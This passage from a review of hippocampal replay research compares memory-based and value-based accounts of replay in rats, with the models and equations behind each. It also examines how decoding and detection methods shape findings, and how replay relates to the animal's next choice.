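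Replay of both tracks was minimal in the first rest of each day, so its strength seems to fade overnight. In the open field, the excess of replays at home moved with the home well when its location changed the next day. If past reward explains the excess, overnight fading could explain why it did not stay at the old home well.

Gupta, van der Meer and colleagues (2010), in *Hippocampal Replay Is Not a Simple Function of Experience*, asked whether rats mostly replay what they have done most often or most recently. Their maze had a central stem and two loops. In each block of trials, rats ran only left laps, ran only right laps or alternated between the two. Rats replayed the loop they were not running, forwards and backwards, even after more than ten minutes on the other one. They did so more often when they had rarely run that loop. Some replays cut across from one loop to the other, a route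 the rats had never taken. According to IGERT, a US graduate training programme, these shortcuts joined a forward replay of part of one path to a backward replay of part of the other.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that replay covers all the paths available in the maze and so helps to maintain the animal's map of it. Replay favored the neglected loop, which agrees with the later results from the eight-arm maze. On its own, this finding is also compatible with planning by comparing options. But in the eight-arm maze, the old goal was replayed more often than the arm the rat went on to choose, which does not fit such a comparison.

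### A model of replay without goals

These experiments identify places that replay favours, but they don't explain how the hippocampus comes to favour them. Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, propose a mechanism that involves no goals or estimates of value. They build on an established family of memory models in which recalling an item brings back the context in which it was learned, which then cues other items.

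In a maze, each item is a place. The context is a running blend of the places the animal has just passed through. When the animal reaches place $f_t$, the model retrieves the context already associated with that place, $c_{f_t}$, and mixes it into the current context:

$$c_t = \rho\, c_{t-1} + \beta\, c_{f_t}$$

Here $\beta$ is 0.75 and $\rho$ keeps the overall strength of the context constant from step to step. On a first run through new places A, B and C, the context at C contains 0.75 of C's own context, about 0.50 of B's and about 0.33 of A's. Neighbouring places therefore share much more of their context than distant ones do.

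At each step the model strengthens two sets of connections between the current place and the current context. One set, $M^{fc}$, leads from places to contexts, and the other, $M^{cf}$, leads from contexts to places:

$$\Delta M^{fc} = \gamma\, c_t f_t^{T}, \qquad \Delta M^{cf} = \gamma\, f_t c_t^{T}$$

After the run, A's context cues B and, more weakly, C. C's context includes traces of A and B, so recall can also run backwards. The forward links are stronger because, on the first run, A's context becomes part of the contexts of later places, but not the reverse.

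Salience affects the learning rate $\gamma$, which is 1.0 for an ordinary place, 1.5 for a rewarded one and 2.0 for one with a large reward. Novel places also get a higher rate than familiar ones. Reward therefore affects replay by changing how firmly the animal stores a place during a visit, and the model doesn't need to use a value during replay.

A replay begins when one place is reactivated. In sleep, the starting place is largely random, whereas in waking rest the animal's surroundings make replay more likely to start where it is sitting. The more strongly a place activated its context in the session just finished, the less likely the model is to start a replay there. This prevents the best-learned places from dominating replay, so older or weaker memories can also be replayed.

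The first place brings back its context, which cues the next place. The probability of each candidate $i$ is

$$P(i) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{[M^{cf} c_{t-1}]_i}{0.14}\right)$$

where the candidates exclude any place that has already appeared in the same replay. The model draws one place from this distribution, blends its context into the current one and repeats the process. At every step there is a 10% chance that the replay ends, and it also ends if an item from outside the task comes up. Each reactivation slightly strengthens the connections again, at a rate of 0.001. In the model, this is how replay consolidates memory.

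Several known patterns follow from this view. An animal tends to replay forwards at the start of a track and backwards at the end, because replay usually starts from where it is sitting. A larger reward at the end increases backward but not forward replay, as it does in rats, because backward replays begin at the rewarded place, which is strongly encoded. In a two-armed maze, a chance reactivation of a place on the other arm changes the context, and the replay continues there. Places near the junction share context with both arms, so a replay occasionally crosses from one to the other. Such shortcuts made up about 0.5% of replay events in the simulations. If the animal runs only one arm, suppression of that arm makes replay of the other more common, as Gupta and colleagues found.

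Zhou and colleagues used one set of parameters throughout and aimed to match the pattern of each result but not its size. The model replays neglected paths more often largely because of its suppression rule, which is an assumption. They suggest that the rule could reflect fatigue in cells that have recently been very active. Remote replay and shortcuts depend less on the rule, since both also occurred in simulations where the animal alternated between the arms and suppression was equal for each arm.

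The simulations did not include the eight-arm maze, but the model could explain why replay of an old goal might peak after the milk has gone. Repeated rewards would strengthen the memory of the arm while frequent visits suppressed its replay. Once the rat stopped going there, the suppression would lift and the strong memory would remain. This explanation requires suppression to change within a few trials, but in the model it depends on the whole preceding session.

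Zhou and colleagues accept that brain systems involved in decisions could sometimes use replay, even if a process without goals generates it. But because such a process can produce patterns like backward replay from a reward, these patterns alone are no longer evidence that replay exists to improve choices. The model makes predictions that could distinguish it from accounts based on value. A striking event that brings no reward should affect replay in the same way as a reward does. A change in reward should also alter how often an animal replays a route, even when only one route is available and replay cannot improve any choice.

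## The view that replay updates values for later choices

In the eight-arm maze, replay did not direct the rat's next choice. This counts against planning at decision time, but not against background planning, in which replay uses a world model long before the choice it affects. Such replay would also draw on memory, since the rat has to recall how the places connect, so replay can involve both planning and memory.

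Research on people suggests that the same brain can use replay in more than one way. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had recently visited less. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* reports that replay away from the task was related to how well people later revised their plans.

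### Gain and need

A rat has far more experiences than it could replay in a pause, so a theory of background planning has to specify which ones are worth replaying. In 2018, Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed a rule for choosing them. According to *Exploring replay*, they combined two ideas from artificial intelligence. In Dyna, a program learns from remembered or simulated steps as well as real ones. In prioritized sweeping, the program first updates the values of the places that lead to a surprise.

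The rule applies to an animal that stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each place $s$. This is the total reward it expects after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. A reward $i$ steps away counts $\gamma^i$ times its size, and $\gamma$ was 0.9 in the simulations. Suppose the animal replays a single step, in which action $a_k$ led from place $s_k$ to place $s'_k$ and brought reward $r_k$. It then updates one value:

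$$Q(s_k,a_k) \leftarrow r_k + \gamma \max_a Q(s'_k,a)$$

This update, known as a Bellman backup, is useful only if it changes the animal's policy $\pi$, the probability of each action in each place. Let $v(s)$ be the discounted reward the animal can really expect from its current place $s$, and $q(s,a)$ the reward it can expect after taking action $a$ there. The benefit of moving from the old policy to the new one is

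$$v_{\text{new}}(s)-v_{\text{old}}(s)=\sum_a\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\big]q_{\text{new}}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{a,s'}\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a)\big[v_{\text{new}}(s')-v_{\text{old}}(s')\big]$$

where $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to place $s'$. The first sum is the benefit of acting differently here, and the second is the benefit from the next place onwards. The same equation holds at the next place and the one after it, so it can replace the last bracket again and again. The result adds up the first sum for every place, weighted by how often and how soon the animal will be there. But one replayed step changes the policy at $s_k$ only, so all the other terms are zero. The benefit of the update is therefore gain times need, where

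$$\text{Gain}(s_k,a_k)=\sum_a\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s_k)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s_k)\big]\,q_{\text{new}}(s_k,a)$$

$$\text{Need}(s_k)=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\Pr(S_{t+i}=s_k\mid S_t=s,\ \pi_{\text{old}})$$

Here $S_t$ is the animal's location at time $t$. Gain is the extra reward per visit to $s_k$, and need is the expected number of future visits, with later visits discounted more. In practice the animal has to use its own estimates of $q$.

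For example, suppose a rat chooses at random at an outlying junction, A, where one turn leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. If, after a replay, the rat always takes the better turn, the gain is 0.5. The rat will reach A in 15 steps, so the need is $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.2, ignoring later visits. At a central junction, B, the rat already takes the better turn, again worth 1, nine times out of ten, so a replay can gain only 0.1. But B is one step away, so the need is 0.9. The update is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 at A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at B, so the rat should replay A first.

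A change in the rat's location or in the reward can put B's update ahead of A's. If the rat starts in a different arm, from which its usual route still crosses B next but reaches A only after 22 steps, the need for A falls to about 0.1 and its update is worth 0.05. If the reward beyond A instead shrinks to 0.8, the gain at A falls to 0.4 and its update is worth 0.08.

Under this rule, an update has no value if it would not change behaviour, however often the rat visits the place, so replay should concentrate on mistakes. Antonov, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism and pessimism in optimised replay*, show that when a person keeps choosing bad actions, the rule can favour replaying those actions rather than good ones.

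An animal following the rule would have to know how an update will change its policy before deciding whether to make it. Mattar and Daw accept that this is unrealistic. Their theory identifies the most useful replay but doesn't explain how a brain could find it.

### Why replay should run in both directions

Reverse replay follows from gain. Suppose a rat finds an unexpected reward of 1 at the end of a track. Updating the last step before the reward now has a high gain, because it makes the rat more likely to repeat that step. The update sets the step's value to 1. The step before it now leads somewhere valuable, so updating that step has a high gain too, and its value becomes 0.9. The next step back gets 0.81, and so on towards the start. Because each update raises the gain of updating the step before it, the replay runs backwards from the reward.

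Foster and Wilson suggested something similar when they described reverse replay in 2006. They proposed that a dopamine signal accompanies the replay and fades as it goes on. Cells with place fields near the goal fire first and would be paired with the most dopamine, so value would increase along the path to the goal.

Need is highest just ahead of the rat, so when no update offers much more gain than another, the rule prioritises the places the rat is about to visit, which produces forward replay. A forward replay can also extend one step further each time and update the values of all the earlier steps in the sequence. In the simulations, forward replay therefore occurred mostly before runs and reverse replay mostly after them, as Diba and Buzsáki had found in rats.

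The modellers built in some of this agreement. They let a forward sequence continue only through the action that the agent already rated best, so forward replay was bound to resemble the agent's upcoming path. They also gave every update a minimum gain of $10^{-10}$, which kept replay going after the agent had little left to learn. The reverse sequences are a stronger result because they arise from how each update changes the gain of the next.

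### What happens when the reward changes

The theory also predicts that increases and decreases in reward affect replay differently. In the simulations, the agent chose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{5Q}$, so it usually, but not always, took the best action. If running on is worth 1 and the alternative is worth nothing, the agent runs on 99.3% of the time. If the reward then quadruples, the agent runs on almost every time, for a gain of about 0.03. If the reward instead disappears, the gain is zero because the alternative is also worth nothing.

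If the alternative is instead worth 0.5, the agent switches to it when the first reward disappears, and the gain is about 0.42. A drop in reward should therefore increase replay when the animal has a better option, but not on a track where it can only run to the other end.

The main test on a track comes from *Reverse replay of hippocampal place cells is uniquely modulated by changing reward* (Ambrose, Pfeiffer and Foster, 2016). Five rats ran back and forth for liquid chocolate at both ends. In one experiment, the amount at one end quadrupled for some laps, and in another it fell to zero. Reverse replay became more common at the end with the larger reward and less common at the end with none. Forward replay did not differ significantly between the ends in either experiment. Foster told Sleep Review, a trade magazine, that the pauses at the food are important because the rat understands its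 earlier experiences only once it gets there.

The theory explains the asymmetry but did not predict it, because the experiment came first. The drop in replay after the reward disappeared is evidence against ordinary prioritized sweeping, in which any large surprise triggers updates. But Zhou and colleagues' memory model also produces the effect of a larger reward, without using values during replay.

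When the chocolate returned to one end, reverse replay was more common there than at the unchanged end, although both ends gave the same amount. This result is harder to explain by the size of the reward. The rat had presumably learned to expect nothing at that end, so the normal reward was again better than expected. In the theory, such a reward has a high gain because it restores a value that had fallen.

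*Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling* reports a similar effect in later recordings. On a familiar track, reverse replay at one end occurred 0.0033 times a second when both ends gave equal rewards, and 0.0128 times a second when that end gave more. The experimenters used a drug to suppress the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine that signals unexpected reward. On the familiar track, the increase was just as large with the drug. The preprint of the same work reports that, in a new environment, reverse replay increased with reward only when dopamine signalling was intact. Dopamine may therefore matter most while the rat is still learning where the rewards are, but some effects of reward on replay do not require a value signal from this area.

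### Reward or surprise

Experiments often fail to separate reward from reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, designed a task that separates them. Six rats explored a maze whose three arms gave sucrose with probabilities of 75%, 50% and 25%. No arm gave sucrose twice in a row. Once the rats had learned these odds, the same amount of sucrose was a bigger surprise in the worst arm than in the best. After 15 daily sessions, the experimenters changed the odds in the best and worst arms to 87.5% and 12.5%, and for the last two sessions they swapped those two arms.

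Roscow and colleagues then fitted a model to each rat's choices. The model updated its values after every trial, and between sessions it replayed some of the rat's earlier trials and updated the values again. They compared four ways of selecting the trials to replay: at random, by expected reward, in proportion to recent prediction error, or always from the choice with the highest recent prediction error. Only the last method fitted the rats' behaviour significantly better than a model with no replay, and a single replayed trial between sessions was enough. This method gave the best fit for four of the six rats, and the proportional method gave the best fit for the other two.

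These two methods had one more adjustable parameter than the others, which could have helped them fit the data. But when Roscow and colleagues shuffled the order of the trials, no kind of replay improved the model, so the extra parameter is unlikely to fully explain the better fit.

The models treated good and bad surprises alike, which seems to conflict with the results on the track. Gain can reconcile the two, because a rat that finds an arm disappointing can try another arm, whereas a rat on a track has no better place to go. However, Roscow and colleagues did not test replay chosen by gain times need, so their results support updates driven by surprise without favouring that rule.

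They looked for neural evidence in three more rats, recording 617 units in CA1 and 1,406 in the ventral striatum, a region that receives input from the hippocampus and helps to represent value. They checked which pairs of cells that had been active together in the task were active together again in ripples during the two hours of rest afterwards, but did not decode paths. Among pairs with one cell in each region, those that reactivated most strongly had tended to fire as the rat approached an arm where it expected sucrose, more so in the best arm than in the middle one. Their activity fits expected reward better than surprise. The clearest signal of prediction error came from pairs within the striatum, which were more active after a less expected reward.

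The behaviour suggests that surprise selects what the brain replays, but the hippocampal recordings do not show this directly. Roscow and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings cannot distinguish between the competing hypotheses, since other parts of the circuit may matter.

### Goals that change faster than replay

In the eight-arm maze, Gillespie and colleagues found that replay of an old goal continued well after the rats had stopped going there, which is a serious problem for the theory. If replay updates values for the current goal, it should change about as fast as behaviour, because the need for an arm falls once the rat stops going to it, and there is little left to gain from updating the arm once the rat knows it is empty. Slow learning of need could not account for the lag either, because the simulated agent revised its expectations of where it would go next almost completely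 after each step.

In *Prioritizing replay when future goals are unknown*, Sagiv, Akam and colleagues (2025) note that replayed destinations lag behind current goals, which seems to contradict the idea that replay plans routes to those goals. They respond by formalizing the alternative view that replay updates information about routes and so builds a "cognitive map". Their approach involves a geodesic (shortest-path) representation.

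The argument for such a map follows from the same rule. An animal's goals change when food moves, or when it becomes thirsty instead of hungry, so a route that is useless now may be useful later. If $P(g)$ is the probability that place $g$ will be a future goal, the expected benefit of an update is

$$\sum_g P(g)\,\text{Gain}_g\times\text{Need}_g$$

with gain and need worked out as if $g$ were the goal. Suppose the current goal has a probability of 0.8 but the rat already knows the way well, so that the gain is 0.01. With a need of 0.9, that goal contributes only about 0.007. Another place, with a probability of 0.1, a gain of 0.2 and the same need, contributes 0.018. The rat should therefore work on the route it is less likely to need, because it has more to learn about it.

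This view can also explain why replay lags behind a rat's choices. A rat can change its choice after one or two empty visits but estimate the probability of future goals from much longer experience. Replay that depends on those probabilities would then change slowly and include arms that had not yet been goals.

In the eight-arm maze, however, old goals did not normally return within a session. A rat that had fully learned this should have given the old goal a low probability, so the explanation works only if the rats had not learned the rule or were preparing for later sessions. Researchers might also choose the probabilities to fit whatever the rats replayed. An experimenter could avoid this by controlling how often old goals return. If the account is right, rats should replay old goals more when those goals often become useful again, even if the goals' past rewards are the same.

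### Replay that builds a map

Replay might also prepare later choices without updating values. In *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) propose that replay records where each place lies in relation to objects, walls and rewards. The proposal builds on cells in the entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the input to the hippocampus. Grid cells there fire in a regular pattern across space and can indicate the animal's location. Object-vector cells fire when the animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object, whatever the object or room.

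When a rat discovers a home well, the two kinds of cells could together replay an imagined journey away from it. The hippocampus would link each place along the way to the direction and distance of the well. If the rat later arrives three steps south of the well, it recalls this link and knows to go north, even if it has never made that trip. The modellers call this a memory of future behaviour.

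The order of replay matters much less when replay records directions than when it updates values. A Bellman backup passes value only between neighbouring places, so a random replay must visit most places many times before the values are right. A replay that records directions needs to visit each place only once, by any route, if the animal keeps track of its imagined position without error. When the modellers added errors, repeated replays averaged them out. The agent could then find its way home more accurately, and with fewer replays, than one that replayed value updates. In this model, repeating a replay both consolidates a memory and improves later choices.

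Bakermans and colleagues tested the idea on the recordings from Pfeiffer and Foster's open arena. They predicted that after a cell fired at a location in a replay, it would fire more when the rat was physically at that location. To find the replayed location of each spike, they decoded the path using only the other cells, so that the cell's own place field could not influence the result. They then compared the cell's firing across the arena before and after the replay.

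Firing increased at the replayed location after replays at the home well, but not after replays elsewhere, even when the researchers matched these for time within the session. The increase remained when they counted only spikes whose replayed locations were more than 50 centimetres from home, so it wasn't just a change around the well. On the second day, when the home well had moved, some cells began firing more at a certain distance and direction from the new well and less at the corresponding position near the old one. These cells also took part in more replays from home.

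This is evidence that replay helps to build a map the rat could use later, and the researchers had published the prediction before testing it. But the data are correlational. A cell that is already forming a new place field might fire in a replay before the rat next visits that location, in which case the replay would reflect the change without causing it. The analysis also measured changes in firing, not behaviour, so it doesn't show that the rats used the new map to get home.

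Bakermans and colleagues used a second set of recordings, from a maze of four rooms, to test whether the effect extends beyond rewards. Halfway through, some doors locked without any visible change. Cells that fired outside their place fields while the rat sat at a locked door were more likely to develop new fields afterwards. The recordings included too few cells to decode whole paths, so these spikes are only an indirect sign of replay. Bakermans and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

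## How detection methods shape what replay appears to show

Before researchers can test whether replay matches a rat's next choice, they must decide which stretches of activity count as replay and which place each one represents. They choose how to pick candidate events, how long a window to decode, how far and how smoothly the decoded position must move, what scrambled data to compare it with, and when a path counts as leading to a particular arm or well. The two experiments at the centre of the dispute about planning differ in nearly all of these choices.

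### Long paths in one study, any location in the other

| Step | Open arena (Pfeiffer and Foster) | Eight-arm maze (Gillespie and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate events | Bursts of firing while the rat was nearly still | Ripples |
| Decoding | 20-millisecond windows | Estimates every 2 milliseconds from a state-space decoder |
| Test of the decoded path | At least ten steps of under 20 cm, ending at least 40 cm from the start | Spatially continuous positions |
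| Place assigned to the event | Where the path ended | The part of the maze with most of the decoded probability |
| Share that passed the test | 25% to 44% of bursts, depending on the session | About 95% of ripples |

The two percentages don't conflict, because they measure different things. The open-arena figure is the share of bursts that depicted a long, unbroken path. The eight-arm maze figure is the share of ripples in which the decoded position did not jump around, even if it moved only a few centimetres or not at all.

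Each rule could exclude events relevant to planning. The filter in the open arena removes any event that depicts only the home well or only a short part of the route to it. If a rat sat less than 40 centimetres from the home well, a replay running straight from its position to the well would not qualify. The finding that replay matches the coming route therefore applies only to long paths.

The rule used in the eight-arm maze keeps short and motionless events, but it weights an event that depicts one spot in an arm the same as a run down the whole arm. It could also miss short looks ahead. If a replay starts at the rat's position in the central box and extends only a little way into the arm the rat then chooses, most of its probability lies in the box and the event counts as local. The separate analysis of outward replays by Gillespie and colleagues addresses the first problem, but probably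 not the omission of paths that stayed mostly in the box.

### Decoding with a model of movement

The standard decoder treats every window independently, so each window must be long enough to contain several spikes, which limits what the decoder can detect. With 20-millisecond windows and positions 3 centimetres wide, the decoded speed can only be a multiple of 1.5 metres a second. Researchers usually then fit a straight line through the decoded positions, which assumes that the replay moves at constant speed throughout the event.

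Denovellis and colleagues replaced both steps with a state-space model, which combines the spikes in each 2-millisecond step with a rule for how the position is likely to change between steps. Their model allows three kinds of movement:

- In stationary movement, the position stays the same.
- In continuous movement, the position takes a small random step, with a 95% chance of landing within 4.9 centimetres. This allows speeds of up to about 25 metres a second.
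- In fragmented movement, the position can jump anywhere on the track with equal probability.

At each step the model has a 98% chance of keeping the same kind of movement and a 1% chance of switching to each of the others, so one kind lasts 100 milliseconds on average. If $x_k$ is the position at step $k$, $I_k$ the kind of movement and $O_k$ the recorded spikes, the estimate is

$$p(x_k,I_k\mid O_{1:k})\propto p(O_k\mid x_k)\sum_{I_{k-1}}\int p(x_k\mid x_{k-1},I_k,I_{k-1})\,\Pr(I_k\mid I_{k-1})\,p(x_{k-1},I_{k-1}\mid O_{1:k-1})\,dx_{k-1}$$

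The first factor is the likelihood from the standard decoder. The rest is a prior, which the model computes from its estimate at the previous step. A second pass runs backwards through the event and corrects each estimate using later spikes.

The two-place example from the start of the report shows the effect of such a prior. One spike pointed to A and the next to B, each with 91% probability. If the decoder also assumes a 90% chance of staying put between windows, the probability of B is only 17% before the second spike and 68% after it. The decoder therefore requires more evidence to report a move, which makes it less sensitive to stray spikes but can also make a real jump look slower or smoother than it was.

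Denovellis and colleagues applied the model to 25,844 ripples from ten rats on a W-shaped track. They assigned a type of movement wherever its probability reached 80%, and counted a mixture of stationary and continuous movement as slow movement. By this measure, 86% of ripples contained some spatially coherent content, but only 17% included any fast continuous movement and 4% were continuous throughout. A conventional line fit to the same data found a significant path in about 12% of the ripples that the model could classify. So the definition of replay can account for most of the gap between finding content in nearly all ripples and finding replay in a minority of them, even within one set of recordings.

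Slow events were the most common, with 42% of classified ripples containing only slow movement and 23% purely stationary. The slow events depicted places an average of 52 centimetres from the rat, so they did not just represent its current position. About 7% of classified ripples held a stationary position more than 30 centimetres away, most often at a reward well or a choice point. The path filter used in the open arena would have removed events like these, although briefly activating a distant reward well might be one way to represent a goal.

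### Stationary events, random walks and momentum

Researchers disagree about whether so many events are really stationary. In *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, Wu and Wei reanalysed recordings from four rats on a 1.8-metre track. Their model also switches between kinds of movement, but it estimates the speed and randomness of each event from the data instead of fixing them in advance. It classified nearly half of the time in awake ripples as stationary.

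Wu and Wei then ran the model on scrambled data. In the real recordings, 53% of awake ripples contained more than 50 milliseconds of stationary activity. The figure was still 44% whether they shuffled the cells' identities or shifted each cell's place field by a random amount. They conclude that only about 5% of ripples are truly stationary, and suggest that uneven place fields or a few very active cells can hold the decoded position in one place without any coordinated memory of it.

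As a third control, Wu and Wei shuffled the order of the time bins and got 56%, slightly more than in the real data. This comparison is less informative, because an event that depicts one place throughout still depicts that place after its bins are reordered. They also counted a bin as stationary when the model could not distinguish stationary from moving activity, which would raise the figures for both real and scrambled data.

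Denovellis and colleagues also ran controls. When they completely broke the link between spikes and positions, the model could classify only 9% of ripples, compared with 89% in the real data. A gentler scrambling that preserved the local structure of the spike trains still left coherent content in 71% of ripples in one session and 63% in another, compared with 99% and 95% in the real data. Coherent content was therefore more common in the real data than expected by chance, but the chance rate was high under this second control.

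Wu and Wei found that 45% of awake ripples contained at least 50 milliseconds of clear movement. In these ripples, replay moved at an average of 4.7 metres a second, about nine times the rats' running speed. They suggest that the fixed random steps in the earlier model could have made replay look too slow. Event selection may also contribute to the difference, since they required stronger ripples (three standard deviations above the mean rather than two) and analysed only the part of each ripple in which the cells were firing strongly.

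The way replay moves also matters for planning, because a pure random walk has no preferred direction and would reach a goal only by chance. If $\lambda$ is a steady speed, or drift, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the random steps, the average squared distance covered in time $\Delta t$ is

$$\text{MSD}=(\lambda\,\Delta t)^2+\sigma^2\,\Delta t$$

In four times as long, a position following a random walk without drift typically gets twice as far, while one that drifts steadily gets four times as far. On a logarithmic plot of distance against time, these correspond to slopes of 0.5 and 1. The slope was 0.89 for awake events with clear movement. When Wu and Wei pooled all ripples from sleep after the run, it was 0.57, which looks like a random walk. However, the pooled events were a mix of moving, stationary and disordered ones, so the average did not describe any of them well.

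Model comparison tests such descriptions directly. For each model $M$ of how the position moves, the analyst adds up the probability of the recorded spikes over every possible path, weighted by how likely the model makes that path:

$$p(\text{spikes}\mid M)=\sum_{\text{paths}}p(\text{spikes}\mid\text{path})\,p(\text{path}\mid M)$$

A stationary model fits well if the spikes keep indicating one position, and a diffusive model fits well if the indicated position wanders. In a momentum model, the next position depends on the previous two, so the path tends to continue in the same direction at a similar speed. Krause and Drugowitsch (2022) compared models of this kind on recordings from open arenas and, according to Wu and Wei, found that momentum was important for fitting replay. Their model did not allow an event to switch from one kind of movement to another.

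Momentum is more flexible than a fixed drift because the direction can change gradually, as it must when a path bends around a barrier. Wu and Wei argue that their simpler model is enough, but they tested it only on a straight track. Either result makes replay look more like a route than a random walk does. Neither can establish that the route leads to a goal, since a path can keep its direction and still lead to an empty corner.

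### Testing a detector without a ground truth

Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth*, found a partial substitute for the true path that replay lacks. Five rats ran on two new 2-metre tracks, with a rest before and after. The researchers first looked for ordered sequences on each track. They then ignored the order and asked which track the spikes favoured overall, using only cells with place fields on both tracks:

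$$\text{log odds}=\log\frac{\text{summed probability on track 1}}{\text{summed probability on track 2}}$$

They standardised this score against versions of the data in which they had randomly swapped cells' place fields between the tracks. Events that a detector assigns to track 1 should score higher than those it assigns to track 2 if it finds real replay, but the difference should be about zero if it finds only chance sequences.

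To estimate false positives, Takigawa and colleagues shuffled the cells' identities and counted how many of the resulting events were still classified as replay. Every detector had a nominal error rate of 5%, but the actual rates ranged from 2% to 18%. One method, which compares the order of spikes with the order of place fields, had an error rate of about 17% when it used every spike and about 5% when it used one spike per cell. Place cells fire in bursts, so counting every spike treats one piece of evidence as several.

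The choice of shuffle had a similar effect. Shuffling the order of the time bins after decoding gave the most detections at the nominal threshold, but also many more false ones. Decoded positions in neighbouring bins tend to resemble each other even without replay, because cells fire in bursts and place fields are broad. Shuffling the bins destroys this resemblance, so the unshuffled event looks more orderly than its shuffled versions whether or not it traces a path. Shuffling the spike trains or place fields before decoding avoids much of this problem.

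Takigawa and colleagues then adjusted each detector's threshold until its false-positive rate was 5%. The time-bin shuffle now performed worst, detecting the fewest events and separating the tracks least well. At the nominal threshold, requiring an event to pass two different shuffles instead of one had reduced detections from about 50% to 40% of candidates. After the adjustment, the two-shuffle method detected more events than the one-shuffle method (35% compared with 32%). Limiting how far the decoded position could jump was also less useful than setting a stricter significance threshold.

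These differences can determine whether a phenomenon seems to exist. Some researchers have reported "preplay", sequences that appear to depict a track before the rat has ever been on it. After the adjustment, Takigawa and colleagues found no more preplay than expected by chance with any method. Wu and Wei found more than chance when they shuffled time bins, but not when they shuffled cell identities or place fields.

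The open-arena results are fairly reassuring because Pfeiffer and Foster used the more demanding kinds of control, and very few scrambled events passed. In the eight-arm maze, a permissive detection rule may have counted more events without real content. Such events would tend to spread across the arms and hide real differences between them. But they would dilute replay of both the old goal and the upcoming arm, so they do not easily explain why only the old goal stood out.

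The two-track test shows whether events belong to the right track, but not whether they run in the right direction or end at the right place. A detector could therefore pass the test and still assign replays to the wrong goal. The test also scores whole sets of events, so two detectors with equal scores may have selected different events.

### Replay outside ripples

Many studies look for replay only during ripples or bursts of firing. To see what this leaves out, Widloski and Foster reanalysed the 37 sessions from their maze with changing barriers. They decoded all the time the rats spent stopped, in 80-millisecond windows that advanced by 5 milliseconds. They counted an event as replay, whether or not it coincided with a ripple or burst, if the decoded position was well defined, moved smoothly for at least 100 milliseconds, covered enough distance and did better than versions with shuffled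 cell identities.

While the rats were drinking, about 24% of replays contained neither a ripple nor a burst. Averaging over 64 groups of electrodes could hide a small local ripple, so Widloski and Foster also checked each group separately and found that about 20% of replays still contained neither. These replays averaged about 270 milliseconds, and theta power was low, so they were not theta sweeps. Their decoding was somewhat less precise than that of the other replays, but the difference disappeared when the researchers matched the two sets for amount of firing.

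Detection methods that require ripples or bursts miss more replays in some places than in others. Replays without ripples or bursts were more common at random wells than at the home well. The pause at a random well comes just before the trip home, when a plan for the route would be most useful. The paper also describes these replays as occurring closer to the start of movement, though the reported P-value for that difference is 0.3.

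Ripples also depended on which places a replay depicted. In 35 of 37 sessions, they clustered more than expected by chance when the decoded path crossed certain parts of the maze, regardless of where the rat was. Rats in the same barrier layout had similar clusters. Ripples were more likely where many place fields overlapped, particularly those of cells whose fields had changed since the previous session. Selecting only events with ripples could therefore make some places seem more prominent in replay than they are, and might miss paths that avoid those places.

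In the eight-arm maze, an arm with more place fields could have triggered more ripples and so been counted more often. Nobody has shown that this happened there, and in the barrier maze the clusters of place fields had little to do with reward, so this is a weak explanation for the excess replay of old goals. The concern is greater for the upcoming arm, because the rats might have replayed it without ripples in trials where Gillespie and colleagues found no replay of it. Experiments that interrupt ripples as they occur also miss replay that happens without ripples, and Widloski and Foster warn that they may underestimate how much behaviour depends on replay.

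Dropping the ripple requirement is safer for awake recordings than for recordings of rest. Takigawa and colleagues found that awake events on the two tracks still favoured the correct track when ripples were weak. During the rest afterwards, events with weak ripples were indistinguishable from chance, so the researchers recommend keeping a ripple threshold for rest and sleep.

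## Whether replay predicts the animal's next choice

Replay could be related to a rat's next run in three ways. It may favour the path the rat is about to take, on average over many pauses. Its content in a single pause may predict the choice that follows. Or it may improve a prediction already based on the rat's reward history and habits. Many experiments, including the open-arena study by Pfeiffer and Foster, have found that replay favours the upcoming path on average. That is poor evidence that replay improves on a prediction from history and habits, which it must do if the rat is using it to plan.

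### Why replay and choice can match by chance

Suppose a rat chooses the rewarded arm of a two-armed maze on 80% of trials, and replay shows that arm on 70% of trials whatever the rat is about to do. The two agree when both favour the rewarded arm (0.8 × 0.7 = 56%) and when both favour the other one (0.2 × 0.3 = 6%). They match on 62% of trials, so an analyst who expected 50% would see a prediction where there is none. If the rat chooses the rewarded arm with probability $p$ and replay shows it with probability $q$, then

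$$P(\text{match}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) + 2c$$

where $c$ is the covariance between replay and choice. It is zero when the two are independent.

Correcting for these overall frequencies isn't enough if the rewarded arm changes from trial to trial. Suppose the rat has to alternate between left and right and does so on 80% of trials, while replay shows the arm it did not just visit on 70%. Over a session, the rat chooses the left arm half the time and replay shows it half the time, so the frequencies alone predict a match on 50% of trials. But the two will match on 62% even if replay contains no information about the choice beyond which arm came last. To test whether replay contains more than that, the analyst has to compare trials that share the same history.

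Replay can also add information without making predictions more accurate. Suppose a rat chooses the rewarded arm on 80% of trials, and replay shows that arm before 75% of correct choices and 50% of errors, or 70% of trials overall. The rat then chooses the rewarded arm 86% of the time after a replay of that arm and 67% of the time after a replay of the other arm. The rewarded arm is the best prediction in both cases, so accuracy stays at 80% with or without the replay data. A better test compares a model that uses history alone with one that also uses replay, by the probability each assigns to the rat's actual choices. Errors are especially informative because on those trials the rat departs from its habit.

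### More reactivation before correct choices

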